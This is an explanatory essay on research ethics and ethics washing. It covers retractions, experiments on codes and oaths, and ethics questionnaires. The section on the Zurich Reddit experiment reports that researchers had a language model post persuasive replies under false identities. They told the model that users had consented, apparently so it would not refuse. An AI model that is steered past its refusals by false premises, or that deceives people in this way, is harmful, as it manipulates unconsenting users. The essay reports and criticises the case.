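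The follow-up reports 64 retractions and 270 expressions of concern, which warn readers about a possible problem. Two of the institute's researchers disputed some of the findings in a preprint, since withdrawn, saying that a university committee had found possible issues in only 2 of 269 papers. In another case, a university representative told a journal that the authors had wrongly described a study of existing data as a new one. The editors said this explanation did not resolve the discrepancy.

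Some of the mismatches were honest mistakes, and Frank and colleagues dropped 18 papers from their list after journals investigated them. They also chose an institute already under suspicion and focused on its most frequently cited approvals, so the 81% can't be generalized to other institutions. But their method should work wherever papers cite approval numbers, including in AI research. Frank and colleagues want journals to require authors to upload their approvals, which would make the check routine.

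### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Sometimes an ethics committee reviews the right project and gives sensible advice, but the researchers don't follow it. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. To test how persuasive a language model could be, the researchers had one write replies without telling anyone.

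Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. To make the replies more convincing, a second AI model guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the instructions for that model, in which the researchers wrote that the users had given informed consent and that the model need not worry about ethics. The users had not consented, and the researchers may have included the false statement to stop the model from refusing.

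Ho (2025) reported in The Washington Post that a university ethics committee had reviewed the plan as one of four studies in a larger project on political polarisation. The committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. Retraction Watch found that they did not follow this advice. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised. They argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm.

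Their argument has some merit, because people who know they are talking to a machine may respond differently. But it doesn't explain why they never asked the moderators, who said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They could also have tested persuasiveness without deceiving the forum's users. OpenAI had done this with its models, using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, although this method could not show how people would react in a live conversation.

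The review did little to settle who was responsible. The university told 404 Media that its committee's recommendations were not legally binding and that the researchers were responsible for the project. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she did not yet know whether the university or individual researchers had conducted the study, so she could not say whom to investigate.

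This looks more like decoupling than a sham review. The committee identified the main problems in advance, but nobody had to act on its advice or check whether the researchers had followed it. The statement "An ethics committee reviewed this study" would have been true but misleading. The university has since promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

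In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that ethics approval has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and that committees should also review studies afterwards. The Zurich committee could have kept such a review short, since it would only have needed to ask whether the researchers had followed its three recommendations. The review would have come too late to protect the people on the forum, but researchers who expect one have a reason to follow the committee's advice when they receive it.

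## Experiments on codes, pledges and audiences

The Zurich researchers did not follow their committee's advice, but a single case can't show whether ethical guidance usually changes what people do. Researchers can test this experimentally, at least for small decisions, by giving the guidance to a random half of the participants and comparing the two groups.

### The ACM code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it works that way with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

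Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version of it. The others read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone. For each of 11 short scenarios, everyone then chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. One scenario, modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, was about writing software to cheat a test. In another, the choice was between copying company data onto a personal hard drive to work at home and staying late at the office.

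The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any vignette. McNamara and colleagues also tracked whether students had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company. Excluding the two students who had done neither did not change the result.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. The control group also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested the effect of adding the ACM's text to a general statement, not the effect of having principles at all. With only about 50 professionals in each group, a test would also miss a real difference of 15 percentage points more than half the time. In one vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the same option, compared with 50% of the control group, and even that difference was not statistically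 significant. In other vignettes there was little for a code to change. For example, only one of the 63 students would have taken the data home.

The experiment replicated, with software developers, a 1998 study of business students by Cleek and Leonard, which also found no significant effect. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two, including Cleek and Leonard's, that found no difference.

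A news story seemed to have more effect than the code. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them was willing to write the cheating software, while some of the others were. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases might work better than a code. But students who follow such news may already have cared more about ethics. A proper test would tell the story to a randomly chosen half of the students.

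### Values statements in a paid job

Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, observed what people did when they thought nobody could check, whereas vignettes record what people say they would do. They hired 3,907 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, without telling them it was a study. For $1.50, each worker had to copy text into the contact forms of five interior designers' websites. Workers could also earn bonuses by phoning the designers with survey questions. The researchers secretly owned the websites and phone numbers, so they could see who had skipped a form. They let every call go unanswered, so anyone who reported survey answers had invented them. About 20% of workers skipped at least one form, and fewer than 8% claimed a false bonus.

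Before starting, some workers read that the company strove to be honest, ethical and fair. Others read that it gave 5% of its profits to improve the community and the environment, and the rest read nothing about values. Half of each group also learned that the company would check 5% of the jobs.

Both statements of values reduced misconduct, but they added very little when workers also expected checks. Burbano and Chiles think the threat of checks made workers feel distrusted, and so less inclined to share the company's values. The effects were not very strong. Some simple comparisons between groups were not statistically significant, and the differences became clearer only after adjustment for characteristics such as age and income.

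These workers were cheating the company that had made the statement, whereas AI ethics is mostly about harm that a company does to other people, often at a profit. An engineer who admires her employer's values may work harder for it without becoming any more willing to delay its product. The finding that statements worked best on their own therefore may not count against Mittelstadt's view that principles need duties and penalties behind them.

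### Honesty oaths

A pledge requires more of people than a code does, because they have to commit themselves to it. Some professions already use pledges. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) mentions an oath for Dutch bankers and another for business graduates.

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, by Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues, reports the largest experiment. A group of 44 researchers proposed and selected 21 oaths. Then 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game in which they could make money by evading tax. Before playing, each person took one of the oaths, except for a control group. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the tax people paid, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect.

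Ten successes out of 21 is far more than chance would produce. The figure for the best oath is probably a little too high, because the top result in any such comparison is likely to be partly luck. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, though the experts came closer. A company that writes its own pledge therefore has little reason to assume the pledge is a good one unless it tests the wording.

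Other experiments suggest that a typical oath does less. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven studies in which an oath reduced dishonesty slightly on average but increased it in one study. If 40% of people would cheat without an oath, an effect of this size would lower the share to about 35%. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages in a game fell from 56% to 41% when future managers could sign an oath, although the evidence for the overall drop was statistically weak. The oath worked much better against lies that hurt the other player than against lies that benefited both. This is discouraging for the use of oaths against ethics washing, because a flattering claim may suit the company, its investors and its customers.

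A famous result about pledges has failed to replicate, and the journal has retracted the paper that reported it. In that 2012 paper, Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. Governments tried the idea, since moving a signature box costs almost nothing. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six new studies with 5,794 people and found no benefit. All five original researchers were co-authors. The 2012 paper had also included data from 13,488 customers of a car insurer. The bloggers at Data Colada say in *Clusterfake* that those data were fabricated, although they do not know for sure by whom.

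The retraction doesn't mean that oaths are useless. Kristal and colleagues point out that they compared two places to sign and did not compare signing with leaving a form unsigned. In *Collective Honesty?*, which did make that comparison, 2 of 20 people who signed at the top exaggerated their results, compared with 9 of 23 who did not sign. That experiment is tiny, but its result is compatible with the six failed replications.

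### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the hypothesis that people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterwards. If it is real, publishing principles could even make conduct worse. In an influential 2001 experiment by Monin and Miller, participants chose one of five applicants for a job. The outstanding applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some participants, and a white man for the rest. Participants who had the chance to choose the woman or the Black man were then more willing to say that a different job would suit a man, or a white person, better.

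Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated this online with 932 Americans in *Licensing via Credentials*. They found almost no effect for race. For gender, the effect was reversed, and people who had been able to choose a woman showed a weaker preference for men afterwards.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They found no licensing when participants were unobserved, but a medium-sized effect (about half a standard deviation) when participants knew that others would see their answers. They think people relax once they have earned a good reputation with somebody, which would explain why online replications tend to fail. However, the result for observed participants comes from only 546 people, and the range of plausible values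 extends down to zero.

This finding may not apply to ethics washing. A company that announces its principles has an audience, but the experiments are about individuals and their own good deeds. Rotella and colleagues deliberately left out studies in which people took licence from what others had done. Those studies are closer to the situation of an employee whose company has published principles.

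In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021), List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 people and found that 24% more of them shirked when the company advertised its social responsibility, which they interpret as moral licensing. This seems to contradict the result from the job with the interior designers' websites, but the wording may explain the difference. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) notes that, in an earlier version of the study, the main result was significant only when the company said it was donating to UNICEF on behalf of its workers. Workers who read this could feel that they had already done their good deed. Few companies describe their donations this way, and even fewer would describe their AI principles as a personal contribution from their engineers.

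The evidence that ethical statements license bad behaviour is therefore thin. Critics who say that principles make companies worse have better arguments, such as Munn's claim that principles delay laws.

### How audiences react to false claims

Signals that are hard to fake help only if the audience can tell them from those that are easy to fake. In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) studied how consumers respond to false claims about the use of AI. They asked 401 Americans to imagine buying health insurance from a fictitious company that said either that it used AI or that it didn't. In the story, the participants then fell ill, received less cover than they had expected, and learned whether the company had really used AI. They rated the company from 1 (bad) to 7 (good).

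| | Company said it used AI | Company said it did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| **It used AI** | 2.49 (honest) | 2.12 (false denial) |
| **It did not use AI** | 2.44 (false boast) | 3.39 (honest) |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compared honest and dishonest companies that had made the same claim about whether they used AI. Among companies that said they didn't use AI, those that lied scored 1.27 points lower than the honest ones. Among companies that said they did, lying made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that consumers resent a company that hides its use of AI but hardly mind one that falsely claims to use it.

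If we use the same numbers to compare companies that behaved in the same way, however, the false boast did more damage than the false denial. The boast lowered the rating by 0.95 points among companies that did not use AI, and the denial lowered it by only 0.37 points among those that did.

Participants apparently disliked dishonesty, but they also disliked having AI decide their cover, and perhaps even hearing about AI from an insurer. The company that falsely denied using AI had both lied and used AI, so it is no surprise that it did worst. Participants may have been less annoyed with the company that falsely claimed to use AI because they were relieved that it hadn't. The result might be the opposite for a product in which people want AI, such as a translation program, so this experiment doesn't show that exaggeration is harmless to a company's reputation.

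The experiment also doesn't show whether people can detect AI washing, because the researchers told participants the truth. It isn't about ethics either, although a company that falsely denies using AI to decide claims may well be hiding something its customers would consider unethical.

An experiment on whether audiences can recognise ethics washing would have to let participants judge for themselves which companies are doing it. Researchers could collect ethics statements from companies whose records they had already checked, and ask people which companies had kept their commitments. They could then give some participants an extra detail, such as whether the ethics office has ever stopped a product, and see whether their guesses improved.

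### From individuals to organisations

In nearly all of these experiments, a person makes one decision alone, minutes after reading a code or taking an oath. An employee making a decision at work may have read the company's principles only once, three years earlier. None of the experiments measured whether an effect lasted that long.

The decisions in the vignettes are also simpler than those developers face at work. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that developers rarely have only two options. They can ask a colleague, request more time or quietly do nothing. They may also have no say. The ethics staff who spoke to Ali and colleagues knew what they wanted to change, but product managers controlled the schedule, so a code that improved every developer's answers to vignettes would not have helped them much.

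Experiments on individuals could also underestimate the effect of codes. One traditional argument for codes is that they give employees a reason to refuse an order. A developer who says "the code forbids this" may persuade a manager when "I don't like this" would not, and colleagues who have read the same code may back her up. Experiments in which people answer a questionnaire alone don't measure these effects.

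Large companies could test this. A company with 60 product teams could give 20 of them a code of ethics, give another 20 the same code and a reviewer with the power to delay a launch, and leave the rest unchanged. A year later, outsiders who didn't know which team was which could examine what each had released. The teams would talk to one another, which would blur the differences between groups, and a company willing to run such a trial is probably not typical. But the trial would measure changes to products, which neither a vignette nor a tax game can do.

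## Questionnaires that ask researchers about their own ethics

Questionnaires that score people's ethical attitudes are much quicker than trials inside companies, and researchers have recently developed several for people who work with AI and related technologies. The questionnaires' developers can usually show that people answer consistently, but it is much harder to show that people who score well behave more ethically, or even think more about ethics, than people who score badly.

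### REFLECT: open questions on paper

*REFLECTing SPERET* (Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues, 2025) describes two tools for researchers who use eye tracking, which records where people look. People have little control over their eye movements, which can reveal things such as health problems. Both tools concern reflexivity, the practice of questioning the assumptions and values behind one's own work.

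REFLECT consists of open questions in ten groups, on topics such as training data, unintended uses and responsibility for mistakes. One question asks who the project affects, and then "Who haven't you thought of yet?" Participants choose which questions to answer, and the instructions say there are no right answers. The team used REFLECT in two workshops, one at an eye-tracking conference and one at a university. Participants wrote by hand, because the team wanted them to think slowly and stay away from screens. Of the 25 people who attended, five ran out of time, which left 20 sets of answers, eight of them from master's students.

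Privacy was the most common concern, though the workshops' focus on privacy and ethics had primed respondents to mention it. Many respondents assumed their findings applied to people in general, even when their study participants were, as one put it, "Mostly students volunteering because we know them." When asked about misuse, some thought of surveillance or manipulative advertising. Others couldn't think of any or rejected the question, including one basic researcher who replied, "There is no 'system'."

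Open answers can expose assumptions that the writer hasn't noticed. One participant studied how people process English, but wrote that the project would help us understand "general human behaviour". A rating scale would probably have missed this, since the same person could sincerely agree that researchers shouldn't generalise too far. But somebody has to read and interpret every open answer, and two readers may disagree. Hindennach and colleagues developed their second tool, SPERET, partly to avoid this work.

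### SPERET: 26 statements and a score

People answering SPERET rate how strongly they agree with each statement on a scale from 1 to 7. The team drafted 46 statements based on the REFLECT answers, and a postdoctoral researcher and two AI models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed them. The team removed four duplicates and two irrelevant statements, then tested the other 40 on 12 eye-tracking researchers. They dropped 14 statements because the answers to each had a correlation below 0.30 with the total score on the others. A person's score is the average of their answers to the remaining 26.

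To measure how well the items hang together, the team used Cronbach's alpha. For a questionnaire with *k* items,

*α* = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

Variance measures how much people's answers differ. Suppose each of the 26 items has a variance of 1. If the answers to different items are unrelated, the total score has a variance of 26 and alpha is 0. If each person gives the same answer to every item, the total score has a variance of 26², or 676, and alpha is 1. Researchers usually consider an alpha of 0.7 or more adequate.

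In the pilot with 12 people, alpha was 0.874 for the 40 items and 0.936 for the final 26. In a new sample of 20 researchers, it fell to 0.772. This is expected because some items fit badly in a small group only by chance, so dropping the worst ones raises alpha in that group but not necessarily in the next. With 12 people, a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The team kept the item "I believe my research is weakened by relying mostly on student participants", which had a correlation of 0.54. They dropped a very similar item, about whether relying on students made the research less fair, because its correlation was −0.17.

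Alpha also rises with the number of items. A 26-item questionnaire can reach an alpha of 0.77 with an average correlation of only about 0.12 between pairs of items. With five items, the same correlation would give an alpha of about 0.4.

### Why consistency is not validity

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A survey that asked drivers in 26 different ways whether they drive well would probably have a very high Cronbach's alpha, but it might mostly measure their confidence in their driving.

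Hindennach and colleagues have some evidence that their questionnaire is valid, since they based the items on what researchers in the field had written, and pilot participants found the items clear. But they did not compare scores with behaviour, for example by checking whether high scorers delete data they no longer need. They also did not measure social desirability bias and had too few respondents for the usual statistical test of whether the items measure one thing or several.

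Many questionnaires include reverse-scored items, for which agreement lowers the score. SPERET has none, so agreeing with "I trust that other actors (e.g., companies, policymakers) will handle ethical issues downstream" makes a person count as *more* reflexive, as does admitting to sometimes avoiding the thought of misuse. Scoring the avoidance item this way can be defended, because it takes some reflection to notice that one is avoiding a subject, but it is hard to justify for the trust item.

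At least two items in the pilot were promising candidates for reverse scoring. People who saw their role as "producing knowledge, not policing its applications" tended to score lower on the other items (a correlation of −0.47), as did people who thought technical solutions such as encryption could adequately deal with ethical risks (−0.46). Reverse scoring would have made these correlations positive and well above the cut-off, but the team discarded both items.

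Some researchers could lower their score by solving a problem. A researcher who has replaced student volunteers with a diverse sample can no longer agree that relying on students weakens the research, and one who has encrypted all the gaze data has less reason to worry about theft. Much of SPERET is about worry, fear and anxiety, so a researcher who is nervous but changes nothing may score higher than one who has taken precautions and feels calm.

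A SPERET score is also easy to inflate. The 20 people in the second sample had an average score of 4.82, with a standard deviation of 0.64. If an average respondent adds one point to every answer, their score rises to 5.82, about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, that person moves from the middle of the group to above 94% of it.

Alpha would not reveal the exaggeration. If everyone added one point to every answer, the differences between people would stay the same, and so would alpha. If only a random half of the group did, alpha would rise from 0.77 to about 0.86 (ignoring the scale's maximum of 7), because the people who exaggerated would have higher answers on every item. A high alpha can therefore partly reflect social desirability bias.

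Hindennach and colleagues warn that SPERET could itself lead to ethics washing if people inflate their answers to get a higher score, particularly if funders, institutions or admissions committees use the scores to judge them. They therefore recommend using it to help people learn (developmental use) rather than to judge, rank or select them (evaluative use). They want researchers to answer confidentially, with no penalty for a low score, and to discuss their answers with people from other disciplines. They did not test how much people inflate their scores when the scores have consequences, though psychologists have studied this with other questionnaires.

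This is good advice, because a misleading score does less harm if it only starts a conversation. However, the team also wants to use SPERET to compare groups, for instance to see whether compulsory impact statements change researchers' attitudes. Individuals gain nothing by exaggerating in an anonymous survey, but a conference that requires impact statements also teaches its authors what they are supposed to care about. A higher average afterwards could mean that they reflect more or that they have learned the vocabulary. In the abstract of the conference version, Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues (2026) call SPERET a "validated psychometric scale" that enables comparisons between communities. Someone who reads only that phrase may not realise how little the 2025 validation could show.

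### Impression management and self-deception

Confidentiality removes one reason for researchers to exaggerate, but they may still do so without realizing it. *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (Paulhus, 1984) divides social desirability bias into impression management, which is deliberately presenting oneself well to an audience, and self-deception, which is giving an over-positive answer that one believes. A researcher who never thinks about misuse but claims to on a grant application is managing an impression. One who remembers a single conversation about misuse and sincerely concludes "I often think about this" is self-deceived.

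Paulhus tested the distinction between conscious and unconscious exaggeration by giving 511 undergraduates several existing questionnaires for detecting flattering answers, and found that the questionnaires measured two different things. A further study compared people who answered anonymously with people who answered publicly. Scores rose most in public on the questionnaires most closely tied to impression management. Later tests have not always found such a clear division.

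Social desirability questionnaires ask about virtues that almost nobody has, or faults that almost everybody has. UBC Sauder's *Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding (BIDR)* describes a 40-item example. The item "I am a completely rational person" measures self-deception, and "Once in a while I laugh at a dirty joke" measures impression management, since a person anxious to look respectable might deny it. Researchers can then check whether people with high scores on this kind of questionnaire also score well on the ethics questionnaire, or exclude the most extreme scorers.

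Neither method is very precise. Some people really don't laugh at dirty jokes, and a scrupulous researcher may score high on both questionnaires for honest reasons. Excluding that researcher would remove someone an ethics questionnaire is supposed to identify. According to Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding*, newer measures also distinguish exaggeration about "agentic" content from exaggeration about "communal" content, roughly a person's abilities from their goodness towards others. For a questionnaire about ethics, exaggerated goodness is presumably the greater concern.

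Paulhus recommended correcting personality questionnaires for impression management but not for self-deception. That may be reasonable if an inflated view of oneself is part of one's personality. It is less suitable for questionnaires about reflexivity, because reflexive researchers are supposed to notice when their view of their own work is too flattering. A questionnaire that gives self-deceived researchers high scores fails to measure that ability.

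### RAISE and AI-EARS

Two questionnaires published in 2026 have had larger tests than SPERET, and their developers suggest wider uses for them.

The RAISE questionnaire measures engineers' attitudes to responsible AI. Mirsch, Knoth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring attitudes toward responsible AI in engineering*, started with 54 items and revised them with help from 21 experts and a class of engineering students. The final 15 items cover transparency, privacy and avoiding harm, and five are reverse-scored. Some items include a trade-off, such as whether engineers should consider public concerns "even if this increases required time and costs". This makes it slightly harder to agree without thinking, but agreeing still doesn't commit anyone to spending the time or money.

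The survey also included four yes-or-no questions designed to detect social desirability bias. Mirsch and colleagues excluded 38 people who gave the flattering answer to at least three of them, which left 235 engineering students and professionals in Germany. These 235 still gave average answers of 3.9 to 4.1 out of 5. They may really care about responsible AI, or four questions may not have been enough to catch everyone who exaggerated. It would help to know whether the 38 scored higher on RAISE than the others, but Mirsch and colleagues do not report this.

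All three transparency items are reverse-scored and none of the items on avoiding harm are, so answers to the transparency items may correlate partly because of their wording. Mirsch and colleagues had planned five categories but merged three of them after seeing the data, so they recommend testing the new structure on an independent sample.

RAISE's developers are unusually clear that it measures what people believe should matter, which differs from skill in reasoning through a difficult case, and that neither guarantees good behaviour. They suggest using it as an "evaluative tool" in education and training, but warn against judging anyone's professional integrity by it alone. Evaluating a course is less risky than evaluating a person, because individual students have little to gain by exaggerating, but after a course on responsible AI they know what their teacher hopes to hear. In the survey,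 people's attitudes were almost unrelated to how much they said they knew about AI or engineering ethics. If a course raised both knowledge and RAISE scores, evaluators would therefore need other evidence that the knowledge had changed anyone's attitudes.

AI-EARS is a questionnaire for researchers who study language and use AI in their work. Demir and Aydın (2026), in *Construction and validation of the AI Ethics Scale in language research*, interviewed 20 researchers, tested 35 items on 355 people, and used a further sample of 137 to reduce the list to five. One of the five is the statement that it is "important to follow ethical rules when using AI". Researchers are very unlikely to disagree with this. The other four are similar, and none is reverse-scored. Two items about privacy and consent remained after the first round of cuts, but Demir and Aydın later removed them because they did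 not fit the statistical model. They acknowledge that privacy is still important and may need its own questionnaire.

The five items have excellent internal consistency (alpha = 0.92). But when 99 people answered them again after 15 days, their two scores correlated at only 0.41, so the first score accounted for about 17% of the variation in the second. The group's average barely changed, but many people must have changed rank. This is probably because nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, with an average of 23.62 out of 25, so a slightly lower answer to one or two items could move someone far down the ranking.

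Demir and Aydın also compared AI-EARS with a questionnaire on academic integrity and found a correlation of 0.34. They interpret this as evidence of validity, but it is weak evidence because both questionnaires rely on self-report, and people who give flattering answers to one may do the same on the other. They accept that social desirability may have influenced the answers, but still suggest that policymakers use AI-EARS as a "benchmark" when drawing up guidelines. They also suggest that institutions use it to decide who needs training, although the average respondent would already pass if a university set the pass mark at 23.

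| | SPERET | RAISE | AI-EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Items (reverse-scored)** | 26 (0) | 15 (5) | 5 (0) |
| **People in the main test of the final version** | 20 | 235 | 137 |
| **Internal consistency** | 0.77 | 0.67 to 0.77 for the three parts | 0.92 |
| **Average answer** | 4.8 out of 7 | 3.9 to 4.1 out of 5 | 4.7 out of 5 |
| **Check for social desirability bias** | None | Four questions; 38 people excluded | None |
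| **Check against behaviour** | None | None | None |

(For RAISE, the figures for internal consistency are McDonald's omega, a relative of alpha that allows some items to count for more than others.)

AI-EARS has the most consistent answers of the three, but it may be the least informative. If developers keep only items that almost everyone answers the same way, the questionnaire will be short and consistent but reveal little about how people differ.

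### Ask what people did

One remedy is to ask about recent behaviour instead of attitudes. *PAUSE* (Ul Alam, 2026), an online self-check for people who may rely too much on AI, asks how often they did something in the last two weeks, because asking what kind of person they are would invite a more flattering answer. It also includes two short tasks, one of which is to find the main flaw in a research claim. All scoring happens in the user's browser, so users have no one to impress.

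An ethics questionnaire could easily borrow PAUSE's methods, although PAUSE isn't about ethics and Ul Alam says it has no evidence of reliability or validity. The questionnaire could replace "I feel responsible for protecting my participants' data" with "In the last three months, did you delete any recordings you no longer needed?" People can lie about this too, but it is harder to deceive themselves about a specific event, and an investigator could check a sample of the answers. The questions would have to suit the person's work, since a theorist with no participants has no recordings to delete.

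A questionnaire could also replace some of the ratings with a task in which researchers read a study plan and list its ethical problems. This would measure whether they can recognise a problem, which is harder to fake than concern, but it would not show whether they look for problems in their own work.

### Reverse some of the items

Reverse-scored items help correct for people's tendency to agree with everything. Suppose 13 of SPERET's 26 items were reverse-scored. Someone who agreed one point too strongly with every statement would gain a point on 13 items and lose one on the other 13, so their total score would not change.

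Reverse-scored items would fix some of SPERET's problems, including the item about trusting others, but they would be a weak defence against ethics washing. Somebody who is trying to look good would agree more with "I worry about surveillance", disagree more with "It is okay to use someone else's personal data", and gain a point on all 26 items.

### Ask indirectly

*Academics and Generative AI* (Yamamoto Ravenor, 2025) avoids questions such as "Is AI necessary?" because academics may give a cautious or respectable answer while their university's rules are unsettled. Instead, its survey of 214 academics combined answers to several less pointed questions. For example, to estimate how many were ready for exams that allow AI, it first selected respondents who said they were skilled with AI, thought it improved their teaching, and felt able to detect its use. It then counted how many of them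 would let students use AI in exams without restrictions.

Respondents can't easily tell which combination of answers matters, so they will find it harder to aim for a particular result. But every answer is a self-report, and someone who claims to be good at detecting AI may just be overconfident. The researcher also has to decide what a combination of answers means. For instance, one part of the survey is meant to detect signs that people reflect on their own thinking. Respondents pass if they are willing to share their prompts or if they write a comment of at least 20 characters, so someone who writes only "I have nothing to add" would pass.

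### Hide the individual's answer

Randomised response protects people who admit to something embarrassing. A survey might ask researchers whether they have ever used data in a way their participants had not agreed to. Each person secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads must answer "yes", and those who get tails answer honestly, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession. If 60% of the answers are "yes", the coin accounts for 50 percentage points. The remaining 10 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20% of researchers have misused data.

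This protection makes the estimate less precise, because half of the answers carry no information. With 200 respondents, the estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a direct question that everyone answered truthfully. With only 20 respondents, as in the SPERET validation, the margin would be over 40 points, which would make the survey pointless. Respondents also have to understand and trust the procedure, and some will refuse to say "yes" to something they haven't done, even when the coin flip requires it.

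Randomised response can't produce a score for an individual, so a funder could not use it to choose between applicants, but it would suit a conference that wants to know how common a practice is among its authors. It also helps only with impression management. A researcher who believes that the participants had agreed will deny acting without their consent, even with perfect privacy.

### Pay for honest answers

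Researchers can also reward honest answers even when they can't check them. In one method, the Bayesian truth serum, they ask people for their own answer and for a guess at what percentage of others will give each answer. They then pay more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If respondents predict on average that 15% will admit to misusing data, and 30% do, those who admitted it earn a bonus. The method relies on the idea that people who have done something tend to think it is more common than other people do. If that is true, and everyone else answers honestly, a person can expect to earn the most by being honest too.

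Most respondents will not work this out, so they have to take the researchers' word that honesty pays. That may be enough in an anonymous survey, where they have little to gain by lying. It is unlikely to work on a grant application, because a $20 bonus would not persuade many people to admit to something that could cost them $200,000.

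## What happens when ethical reflection is scored

Hindennach and colleagues warned that researchers would inflate their SPERET scores if funders or employers used them, but did not test this. Psychologists have long compared how people answer personality tests when a job depends on the result and when nothing does. Teachers have described what students write when their reflections count towards a grade.

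### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later, broader form, which is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics in the same decade. Under Campbell's law, using a measure to make decisions also damages the activity it is supposed to monitor.

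Suppose the members of a university department fill in an ethics questionnaire every year and discuss their answers frankly. The university then starts using the scores to decide promotions. Goodhart's law predicts that the scores will get worse at identifying the people who reflect most. Campbell's law predicts that the discussions will get worse too, because people will be reluctant to admit doubts in front of colleagues competing for the same post. The damage to the discussions is more serious, since the department could manage without the scores.

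Neither law holds everywhere. An arithmetic exam remains a fairly good measure of arithmetic even when a university place depends on it, because it is hard to get the right answers if you can't calculate. A measure loses more accuracy when people can raise their scores without doing what it measures, such as on a self-report questionnaire, where they only have to circle a higher number.

When an institution uses scores to evaluate people, they could distort the scores by inflating their answers, for example by circling 6 instead of 5. Where people write in their own words, they can also learn the phrasing that assessors like. An institution that picks the highest scorers will tend to select the people who present themselves best.

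Exaggerated answers change who gets selected because some people exaggerate more than others. Suppose applicants differ as much in how far they exaggerate as in how reflective they are, and that the two traits are unrelated and both follow a bell curve. If a funder picks the top 10% of scores, the winners will on average be 1.24 standard deviations above the mean in both reflectiveness and exaggeration. Without any exaggeration, the winners would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in reflectiveness. The scores would still help the funder find reflective people, but they would favour exaggerators just as strongly.

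### How much people fake personality tests

In 1999 Viswesvaran and Ones published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, of experiments in which researchers told people to fake a personality test. *Personality and Social Desirability in Organizational Settings* (Salgado, 2005) summarises this line of research and reports that the fakers scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than other people who answered normally. The difference was 0.72 when the same people answered both ways. Other summaries of the 1999 meta-analysis give slightly lower figures, 0.5 and 0.7. An increase of 0.6 would move an average person above about 73% of honest respondents.

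Actual job applicants seem to inflate their answers less. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) combined 33 studies comparing applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored clearly higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability, but only slightly higher on extraversion and openness to new experiences.

These were different groups of people, so some of the differences may have been real. For instance, an organised person might apply for more jobs. Hu and Connelly (2021), in *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, avoided this problem by combining 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with little at stake. They found larger effects than Birkeland and colleagues did on the two traits that ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless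 in higher education admissions?* (2026) reports.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| **Viswesvaran and Ones** | Instructed fakers and other people | About 0.6 on average |
| **Viswesvaran and Ones** | The same people, faking and honest | About 0.72 on average |
| **Birkeland and colleagues** | Job applicants and non-applicants | Conscientiousness 0.45, emotional stability 0.44, openness 0.13, extraversion 0.11 |
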